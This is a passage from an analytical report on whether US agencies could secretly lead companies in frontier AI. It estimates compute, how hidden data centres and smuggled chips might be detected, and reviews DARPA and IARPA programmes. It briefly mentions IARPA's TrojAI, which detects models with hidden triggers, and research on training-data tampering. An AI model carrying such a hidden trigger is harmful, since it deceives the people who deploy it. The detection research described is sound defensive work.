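At Berg and Ho's mid-2025 price, $9 billion would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents. With their 30% annual improvement in compute per dollar, it would buy about 300,000 in early 2027. Both figures are somewhat high because some of the money would go to buildings, power and cooling.

Berg and Ho project that the United States will have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The agencies' 300,000 would be about 1% of that and a smaller share of the world total.

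| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| El Capitan | About 44,000 |
| Colossus when it opened in 2024 | 100,000 |
| The $9 billion request, at early 2027 prices | Up to 300,000 |
| Largest training run in early 2027, if the trend holds | 1.9 million |
| All US AI chips at the end of 2027, as projected | 27 million |

The officials said they wanted the new chips to run models that companies had already trained. Even if the agencies used every new chip to train a single model, they would have about a sixth of the capacity that the largest training run would use in early 2027 if the trend continues. A year later, the same $9 billion would buy only about a twentieth of the capacity used for the largest run, because training compute grows fourfold a year while the computation that a dollar buys grows by only 30%.

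### Researchers

Few AI specialists go to work for the government. In 2021 about 65% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and fewer than 1% went into government. These figures leave out contractors and mathematicians who learn AI on the job, and the NSA could use both. They also don't measure researchers' ability, and a small group can be very good.

The standard federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, although agencies can pay some specialists more. Leading researchers at AI companies can earn millions. An agency could offer them secret data and unusual problems, but they would be unable to publish most of their work.

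Security clearances shrink the pool further, because the government normally gives them only to US citizens. In June 2026, the administration briefly barred foreign citizens from using Mythos, which shut out some of the engineers who had developed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A secret laboratory that could hire only citizens would have had to build the model without those engineers.

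The Senate Intelligence Committee wants faster clearances, or one-time briefings, for leading AI researchers and companies so that agencies can discuss foreign threats with them. Its bill would also create a fellowship that sends intelligence staff to technology companies and brings them back with what they have learned. Senators who can see classified budgets evidently believe that the agencies can learn from the companies. They might still want such a program if one small office were ahead of the companies, since most intelligence staff would not know about its work.

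### How good secret methods would have to be

Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a secret laboratory with fewer chips would need proportionally more efficient algorithms to make up the difference.

Suppose the largest public training run uses an amount of compute C, and count today's public algorithmic efficiency as 1. Each year public training compute grows g-fold and public algorithmic efficiency improves a-fold. After N years,

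public effective compute = C × (g × a)^N

Now suppose that a secret project has only a fraction f of today's public compute, but its methods are A times as efficient. Its effective compute today is

secret effective compute = f × C × A

To be N years ahead, the project must already have the effective compute that the public will have in N years. Setting the two amounts equal gives

A = (g × a)^N / f

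Berg and Ho use a growth rate of about 4 for g. Research on language models up to 2023 found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which makes a roughly 3. A secret project with a tenth of public compute is plausible, since the $9 billion would buy between a sixth and a twentieth of what the largest run needs. To be two years ahead, its methods would have to be

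A = (4 × 3)^2 / 0.1 = 1,440

times as efficient as the best public ones. At a threefold improvement each year, the public would need log(1,440) / log(3), or about 6.6 years, to make that much progress. The secret team would have to be 6.6 years ahead in methods to be two years ahead overall.

| Lead over public models | Necessary advantage in methods | Equivalent years of public progress in methods |
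|---|---|---|
| None (level with the public) | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 120-fold | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 1,440-fold | 6.6 |
| 5 years | 2.5 million-fold | 13.4 |
| 10 years | 620 billion-fold | 24.7 |

A team with the same methods as the public would need 144 times as much compute to be two years ahead. The ten-year lead some people imagine would take about 25 years of extra progress in methods, which is longer than modern deep learning has existed.

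Both growth rates are uncertain, but changing them does not make a long lead plausible. If public training compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the team needs methods 2,250 times as efficient as the public's to hold a two-year lead, which equals 7 years of public progress in methods. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, the team needs a 360-fold advantage, or 5.4 years of progress. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, it needs a 16,000-fold advantage, but the public would make that much progress in 4.2 years. If their efficiency only doubles each year, the team needs a 640-fold advantage, or 9.3 years of progress.

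The calculation also uses effective compute as the only measure of a model's general ability, although training data and staff skill matter too. A secret team might have better data for intelligence work, but it is unlikely to have better data on mathematics or programming than companies with hundreds of millions of users.

### Ways around the calculation

A single secret breakthrough could supply the whole advantage. Nobody can rule this out, and there was once a lead of about 16 years in one cryptographic technique. But the improvement would have to be 1,440-fold, and three breakthroughs that each made training ten times as efficient would yield only 1,000-fold. The team would also have to find all of them before the companies did, since each public discovery would reduce its advantage.

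Testing a new method also takes computing power. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers test it in increasingly large trial runs. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and work to train than expected. A team with few chips would have trouble finding out whether its breakthrough worked at full scale.

The calculation doesn't apply to narrow tasks. An agency that wants to identify a particular radar from its signals doesn't need to match the largest public training run, and there may be no company working on the problem. For example, a training run of 10^23 operations, a four-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 3, would take 1,000 H100s about three days, and the chips would cost about $45 million. Secret recordings of the radar would matter much more than the number of chips, so an agency could easily be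 many years ahead in this kind of AI.

A government could also start with a company's finished model, which would give it the benefit of all the compute and methods that went into the model. It could then train the model further on secret material at a small fraction of the original cost. This would make the model better at chosen tasks, but its general ability would still come mostly from the company. Any general lead over public systems would therefore be close to the gap between the company's unreleased models and its latest release.

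Finally, a government could take over the companies' chips. The fraction f could then exceed 1, and the team could lead even without better methods.

### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho estimated what would happen if the US government combined the country's private AI computing capacity in one project and spent as large a share of GDP on it as it once did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They were not predicting or recommending such a project. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion at 2025 GDP, and spending on Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

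There are two estimates of how large a government training run could be. The first assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware that gives 30% more computation per dollar each year. Running the resulting chips for 100 days would provide about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second assumes that the project gets nearly all the AI chips that Nvidia is likely to have sold in the United States by the end of 2027. These would be equivalent to 27 million H100s and provide about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

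Berg and Ho's final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 500 times as large as Grok 3's. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 gigawatts. They thought this was feasible because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could get equipment quickly by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'.

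A project on this scale would bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years. Just putting existing chips under one organisation would give it four to five times the compute of the largest single project, equal to about one year of growth.

The lead over the public might be shorter than two years. Compute that grows fourfold a year increases 16-fold in two years. But in the formula, a project with 16 times the public compute and no advantage in methods is only about 1.1 years ahead, because public methods keep improving while public compute catches up. Taking the companies' chips would slow them down and could lengthen the lead, although companies in other countries would keep their chips and continue developing AI.

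Berg and Ho list several reasons the project might fall short. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might prompt the government to start such a project while cutting off its supply of hardware. Heavy government buying could push up prices. Extra money would do little to shorten the trial runs needed before a training run of this size.

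## Whether a large secret AI data centre could stay hidden

A government with enough chips to train a frontier model would still have to house, power and cool them. Most research on whether outsiders would notice comes from studies of how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a future AI treaty. The estimates cover what a rival's satellites and spies could find, but they also help show how large a secret American project could be.

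### What a large site gives away

Investigators could look for a secret data centre by tracing its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from the firms that build servers. A government would struggle to avoid these suppliers by making its own chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and three firms make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

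A large AI data centre takes months or years to build, and satellite images can show the progress. Analysts at Epoch AI use these images to see when builders clear the land, put on roofs and finish work. They recognise AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and often find the address in a building permit.

A running data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 100 megawatts (MW), based on Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of about 10 MW per 10,000. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to release outside.

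A large project also needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that rival states could learn about violations from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage. They can't say how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Staff can stay loyal for years, as they did on the F-117 stealth aircraft programme.

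### Chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out how many of the world's AI chips have a known owner. They describe the figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents.

| Owner | H100-equivalents sold through 2025 |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names | 15.7 million |
| Owners in China | 1.12 million |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |
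| Total | 20.2 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the remaining owners, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is less certain than it looks because nobody traced the chips to a building. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, then used analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies. If the 15.7 million figure is 5% too high, about 800,000 more H100-equivalents have no known owner.

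Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites in its database held about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary, uncatalogued commercial data centres. Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites first and thinks it probably didn't miss many larger than those it found.

### Finding a site from outside

An undisguised site with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The best clue is its cooling equipment. A site of that size could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller AI sites can use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and offices, so they stand out much less.

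Electricity records are weaker evidence of an AI data centre. A utility would notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do this too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

The 10,000 threshold rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, and the analysis doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a disguised site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the same 10 MW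 figure but takes it from Koopmanschap and Barten, so it is not independent support.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of this range would be difficult to hide. They did not analyse larger sites, so 100,000 is not a proven maximum. How much computing capacity can be hidden also depends on power use and heat, so a site of the same size will hold more as chips become more efficient.

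Data from the electricity grid could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that grid operators could often spot an unauthorised AI site that draws only 25 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at thousands of sites, each drawing perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power it sent down its lines with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But the method works only when inspectors can trust the readings, so it could help a government catch a private company but would be little use against a government that controls the data about its own site.

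In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They expect improvements in distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together, to make each site less conspicuous. But splitting up a project would not reduce the number of chips it needs, and would add places where people might notice it.

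### The chips smuggled to China

Chip tracking has already failed on a large scale. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

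Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total for allegations that might be false and raised it for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000.

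The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is its assumption about the share of smuggling that is detected. It puts this share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but this adds only limited support because both estimates draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

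A single smuggling channel may have carried enough chips for a large hidden site. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI's Colossus had when it opened, although some of the chips may never have reached China.

The same case also shows how hard it is to hide such a large operation, since investigators found it. The chips do not seem to have gone to one place. Sellers in China told reporters about orders for dozens, hundreds or occasionally thousands of chips. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips could not easily be used to train one frontier model if they were spread among many companies.

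Smuggling may also explain many of the chips with no known owner. Known cases involve 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the roughly 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself. That total is close to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China, so their figure probably leaves out smuggled chips. If so, the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would account for about two-thirds of the million with no known owner, leaving about 340,000 for all other hidden projects worldwide. Both figures are very uncertain, but the missing chips are more likely to be in China than in a secret American laboratory.

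### A covert project under a treaty

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing capacity a government could hide while cheating on a treaty. The estimate supports its scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the two countries could find about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China cheated as much as it could and used the other 1.5% to train a dangerous military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

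A 1.5% share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 would be about 300,000. The number would be higher by the time of the imagined treaty, in the late 2020s, because the world would have more chips.

These estimates assume that both governments can see the chip companies' customer records, control the supply of new chips and send inspectors into each other's data centres. No government has agreed to any of this for its military computing, so the 1.5% is not an estimate of what the United States or China is hiding now. Without inspections, the share could be larger. The group also favours the treaty, which would be hard to defend if cheating were easy. The long delay is still plausible, because a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could train only small models by the standards of the day and run few experiments.

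### Known buildings with secret uses

Baker and colleagues distinguish finding hidden data centres from checking what known ones are doing. An American agency that wanted to keep an AI project secret from the public would probably need to hide only what a data centre was doing, not the data centre itself. It could put the chips in a weapons laboratory or a classified part of a commercial cloud, where people would expect to see a large, secured computing facility.

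For example, the public knows where the El Capitan supercomputer is and what it is for, but its calculations are secret. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and help analysts estimate its power, but they can't show which model it is running.

It can also be hard to tell who uses a commercial data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Of 856 organisations involved in building China's data centres, at least 88 have documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions, according to the *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) by Strider, a private intelligence company. Such ties do not prove that any particular site does military work.

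An agency could also rent chips that outsiders already count as a cloud company's. The five largest cloud companies had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret contract for 100,000 of these would take up 0.7% of their capacity, far too little to show in Epoch AI's estimates. Some of the company's managers and engineers would have to know, but they might all have security clearances.

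A contract for a million H100-equivalents would take up 7% of the companies' capacity and would be much harder to hide from investors and other customers. The chip shortage of May 2026 is evidence against a very large secret contract, because agencies with that much capacity would probably not have been short of chips.

### How a hidden site would compare with the largest known one

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. In November 2026 its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), compared with the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average.

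The compute formula gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site of each size could do in a 100-day training run if its chips work at 40% of full speed.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site that is mostly detectable without disguise | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Somewhat more than GPT-4 |
| Largest disguised site considered | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Slightly less than Grok 3 |
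| New Carlisle | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 | About 6 times Grok 3 |
| All the unaccounted-for chips in one place | 1 million | 3.5 × 10^27 | About 9 times Grok 3 |

A site with all the world's unaccounted-for chips would be larger than New Carlisle, but someone would have had to gather them and supply about 1,000 MW of power. A hidden site of 100,000 chips is much more plausible. It would have a seventh of New Carlisle's computing capacity and match the largest known site of September 2024. The capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, so a hidden site that stopped growing would quickly fall further behind.

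The largest training run of early 2027 is projected to use 1.9 million H100-equivalents. To match it, a secret laboratory with 100,000 would need methods 19 times as efficient as public ones, or about 2.7 years of public progress in methods. The laboratory could make up some of the difference by training for longer. After a full year it would have done about a fifth of the computation in that run, but by then the companies would have moved on to larger ones.

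A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could still run a company's finished model for thousands of analysts, train that model further on secret documents, or test new methods on models as large as those of 2024. Many specialised military systems, such as a model that identifies radars, would need so few chips that satellites could not reliably pick out the site housing them.

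## What DARPA and IARPA programmes show

DARPA and IARPA pay for much of the US government's riskiest AI research, and they announce most of their programmes. Their contracts and results show which problems officials want solved and how the resulting systems compare with commercial ones.

### How the two agencies work

DARPA has only about 220 government employees and no laboratories. Its programme managers are mostly scientists and engineers who join for three to five years, often from a university or a company. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency trusts these managers to take risks on new ideas. They can also stop funding outside teams that fall behind. DARPA also runs contests with prizes of up to $10 million and pays for small studies, called seedlings, to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". If the agency had a secret frontier model, a contractor would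 probably have built it, and the official in charge would leave after a few years.

Congress gave DARPA about $4.3 billion in regular funding for 2026 and another $467 million through a separate law. For 2027 the administration asked for $5.04 billion, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026).

DARPA requested $974 million for 2026 for a classified project, DAT-06, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). That would be about 20% of the agency's total funding that year. The true share may be slightly lower, because Congress provided less than DARPA had requested for the budget line that contains the project. Some of the agency's other projects may also produce classified results.

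No public document shows how much of DAT-06 is for AI. The project continues the classified part of an older programme on military networks, so much of the money probably goes to work other than AI. If DARPA spent all $974 million on computing for one model, the money would cover about a quarter of the estimated $3.8 billion cost of the largest training run in early 2027. The same amount could have paid for a run the size of Grok 3's.

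Most of the military's secret research takes place outside DARPA. The same 2027 request includes $8.96 billion for an unnamed "Classified Organization", nearly twice DARPA's whole budget. Almost all of that money falls under "operational system development", a category mainly for improving systems already in use.

IARPA works much like DARPA, with temporary programme managers and outside teams, but it answers to the Director of National Intelligence and keeps its budget secret. It chooses problems that matter to intelligence analysts. In its Babel programme, which began in 2012, teams had to build software that could search recorded speech in an unfamiliar language. They had few transcribed recordings to learn from and, in the last round, only a week to finish. In TrojAI, which began in 2019, teams received a collection of AI models and had to find the ones in which someone had hidden a trigger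 for bad behaviour.

Teams in both programmes published their methods, and other researchers could obtain the Babel recordings. Neither programme tried to build a frontier model. But an intelligence agency could use a published Babel method to train a system on secret intercepts, and that system could suit the agency's purposes better than anything an outsider could build.

### Earlier DARPA work on AI

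In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. It was meant to produce a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road at about walking pace. No company was close to selling anything similar, so DARPA was many years ahead of industry. But its lead over open research was short. By 1987 a team under Ernst Dickmanns at a university in Munich had a van that drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty motorway.

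A project called CALO, which began in 2003, was more useful to the public. The research institute SRI International led hundreds of researchers in building an office assistant that could sort email, schedule meetings and learn from its user. SRI then set up a company, Siri, which released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of conference slides, the DARPA programme manager Marge (2026) lists Siri among the technologies that the agency's early investments made possible. The seven years between the start of CALO and the release of the app were not a seven-year capability lead, because DARPA did not have a working Siri in 2003 and the researchers published as they went.

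DARPA had a clearer lead in driverless cars. In 2004 it offered a prize for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert by itself, and the best entry got about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford University team won $2 million. Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. DARPA had shown that the idea could work about four years before the first large technology company took it up. But the races were public, and Google could hire the people who had done well in them.

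By 2018 DARPA was following industry in the most important part of the field. That September it announced AI Next, a multi-year campaign worth more than $2 billion to bring about a "third wave" of AI. Defense Daily's *DARPA Releasing New Project Opportunities For 'Third Wave' AI Research* describes this wave as centred on partnerships between people and machine learning systems. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI had released its first GPT model three months before the announcement.

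Marge's slides chart more than 30 notable AI systems from 2013 to 2025 by the computation used to train them. Companies or universities built all of them. A public chart would leave out a secret system, but DARPA still had no large model of its own to show.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. An earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, used specially written programs on an unusual operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, and teams could build on language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

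*SoK* (2026) gives the most detailed account. It is by Zhang, Park and colleagues, a group that includes competitors and organisers. Forty-two teams entered the competition, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, imitating old ones, so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems then ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene.

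A typical system worked on a flaw in these steps:

1. A program called a fuzzer made thousands of random changes to the software's input and watched for a crash.
2. Where random changes were unlikely to work, a language model read the code and wrote a short program to produce more suitable input.
3. Once an input caused a crash, a language model looked for the cause and wrote a repair, or patch.
4. The system rebuilt the software, checked that the same input no longer caused a crash, and usually ran the software's own tests.

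Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw. They could also earn points for judging whether a bug report was correct and for grouping related findings. Late answers could earn as little as half their full value, and inaccurate ones reduced the score.

Results in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge improved a great deal between the semifinal and the final, according to DARPA (2024) and *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025).

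| Result, all teams together | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws in the final to 63, though some reports give 70. The teams provided 11 patches for real flaws, and patches took 45 minutes on average.

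The teams spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They found 72 different flaws, at an average cost of about $5,000 each. DARPA's own figure of about $152 is much lower because it is the cost per successful task. A task could be a crash, a patch, a judgement on a report or a group of findings, so one flaw could count several times, and several teams often found the same flaw. Neither figure includes the two years of development or the $29.5 million in prizes.

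The contest was largely a test of engineering. Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung Research, won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up. But Zhang and colleagues found that it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. They also tried simple methods in the laboratory on the contest's 63 flaws. An ordinary fuzzer found 34. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, patched 33 for a total of about $120 when they gave it inputs that caused the crashes. It was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been publicly available since February 2025. A system that merely applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

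The finalists did solve many problems that the simple methods could not, especially in Java programs, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23 flaws. DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

By then, general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Mythos needed much less help to find flaws in real software. No one has published a comparison of Mythos with the 2025 systems on the same flaws, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the contest's teams had needed many separate programs to get good results from 2025 models, and every team released its code. DARPA helped show what commercial models could do in computer security, without gaining a secret lead over the companies that made them.

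### AI pilots in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme worked on software that flies a fighter aircraft in a dogfight, a battle at close range. The public cannot buy such software. The AI pilots learned mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a program flies a simulated fight, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. It can repeat this millions of times without risking an aircraft. In a 2020 contest that DARPA streamed online, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.

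For real flight, which was harder to arrange, the programme used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can control it. On the first AI flights, in December 2022, the software fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a human pilot sat on board in case anything went wrong. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Those differences matter because software that has learned to exploit a simulator's mistakes may do badly in the air.

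In 2023 the software flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the tests the following April in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, the programme had flown 21 test flights, and the safety pilots never had to take over. Breaking Defense reported that officials called the results impressive but would not give the AI's win-loss record, citing national security. The public therefore knows that the software could fly the aircraft safely in a dogfight, but not whether it was better than a good human pilot.

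The Air Force continued the work with the same aircraft in April 2026, in tests called HAVE HEAT. AI software used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed Martin built the sensor and supplied the software, so it had good reason to present the tests favourably, and reliability is hard to judge from 27 successes without knowing the number of failures.

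A second set of tests that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's AI on the aircraft and tried out rules to keep the software within limits set by people. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the Air Force revealed both sets of tests only on August 4. It plans to add a radar next, and in 2024 it asked companies for one that AI could control directly, including in modes "inaccessible or unachievable by human use".

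DARPA's own follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, deals with combat between several aircraft at longer range. The armed forces are almost certainly ahead of the public in this kind of AI, since no civilian business needs software for air combat. But an AI pilot, like a chess program, doesn't need to be able to write essays or prove theorems, so its success is not evidence that the armed forces have a better frontier model.

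### What DARPA is working on now

Programme announcements are more informative than the summary tables of the 2027 budget request, which give no total for AI. The 2025 tables had a line for "Information & Communications Technology", with $353 million. The 2027 tables group research by military purpose, under names such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Access and Awareness", so outsiders can no longer make even a rough estimate of spending on computing research.

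| Purpose | Programme | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Building frontier models | None announced | – |
| Reliability and security | AI Forge | Make the most capable models easier to understand, control and protect |
| Military autonomy | DISCORD | Generate battle tactics and adapt them as conditions change |
| Military autonomy | DICE | Let groups of AI systems coordinate without a central controller |
| Mathematics | MATHBAC | Develop a theory of how AI agents communicate, to speed up scientific discovery |

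AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, is the programme most closely connected to frontier models. In January 2026 representatives of eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from the armed forces and intelligence agencies to agree on a list of problems. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), university teams will work on 15 of them, such as how to tell why a model failed and how to protect it from an enemy who tampers with its training data. The companies are to provide access to their models, and the government will contribute problems and realistic data.

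DISCORD is meant to give commanders several possible plans that can change during a battle. According to the contract-listing site FedOps, its tactics engine would combine live sensor data with detailed simulations. This description is public, but companies that want to bid must request a non-public document to learn how DARPA will judge their proposals, according to another listing site, Sweetspot (2026). DICE and MATHBAC are more theoretical. Granted AI, which lists research funding, describes DICE as a search for "theory and algorithms", and DARPA wants MATHBAC to produce new mathematics that could apply to many kinds of AI agent.

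Other projects are narrower. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* lists work in the 2026 budget on machine learning for watching ships at sea, partly self-driving escort craft, and ethical benchmarks for autonomous weapons and other military systems. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* says the office that runs AI Forge also wants AI that uses far less energy, so that it can work on equipment in the field. A large improvement in energy efficiency could also lower the cost of training and so make a small secret laboratory more capable. But saving energy when a model runs is a different problem from training a better one, and most companies would pay well for a solution to either.

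### What officials say about competing with companies

DARPA officials describe building large models as a job for companies. When DARPA announced AI Forge in June 2026, the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, said, "The frontier AI companies build and commercialize massive, high-capability models and compute." Two months later, Marge told a conference that DARPA could take advantage of the "$3T already spent" by industry on AI. Marge justifies government research by arguing that companies aim for speed and usefulness, while armed forces need AI they can trust when an enemy is trying to make it fail. According to the conference slides, the market will not produce such AI without help.

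The Pentagon's chief AI officer takes the same position. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the department must "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation, and noted that frontier AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025. That is about 25 times DARPA's total funding for 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had recently attended a classified briefing on the AI race with China, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026 that private companies, not "government-funded labs", were leading the new wave of AI (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

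Officials are asking Congress for money and companies for help on the basis that the government relies on commercial models, and the spending is consistent with that. They could still be protecting a secret programme, but this evidence makes it less likely.

### What the open programmes might leave out

These programmes are good evidence of DARPA's public work but much weaker evidence about the fifth of its budget that is classified, because agencies publish their least sensitive work. DARPA would never have lent a secret model to the AI Cyber Challenge, an open contest whose entrants had to release their code, so the contest would have used commercial models whether or not the government had something better. The same is true of university research in AI Forge.

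Open work can also become secret once it succeeds. DARPA began paying companies to study stealth aircraft in the mid-1970s under fairly light secrecy, and the Pentagon tightened it sharply when Lockheed's design worked. Work on AI pilots has also become more secret. DARPA streamed the 2020 simulator contest and published the score, officials withheld the results of the 2023 dogfights, and the 2026 intercepts used classified sensor data. Anyone judging military AI from published results would tend to see the early versions and miss later improvements.

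This objection is strongest for specialised systems. A classified team could take the published work on AI pilots and improve it with secret radar data, a few hundred chips and some test aircraft, all of which DARPA or the Air Force could easily afford. The same team could not use the AI Cyber Challenge's results to build a secret frontier model, because the contest's systems depended on models that companies had spent billions of dollars developing.

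A sudden stop in publication can sometimes reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. This test is harder to apply to AI because companies have also become secretive about their training methods, for commercial reasons, so a drop in papers from Google or OpenAI would not be evidence of a secret government programme. It would be more suspicious if several university teams that DARPA was funding to work on the same new training method all stopped publishing at once.

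## What officials and leaked documents say

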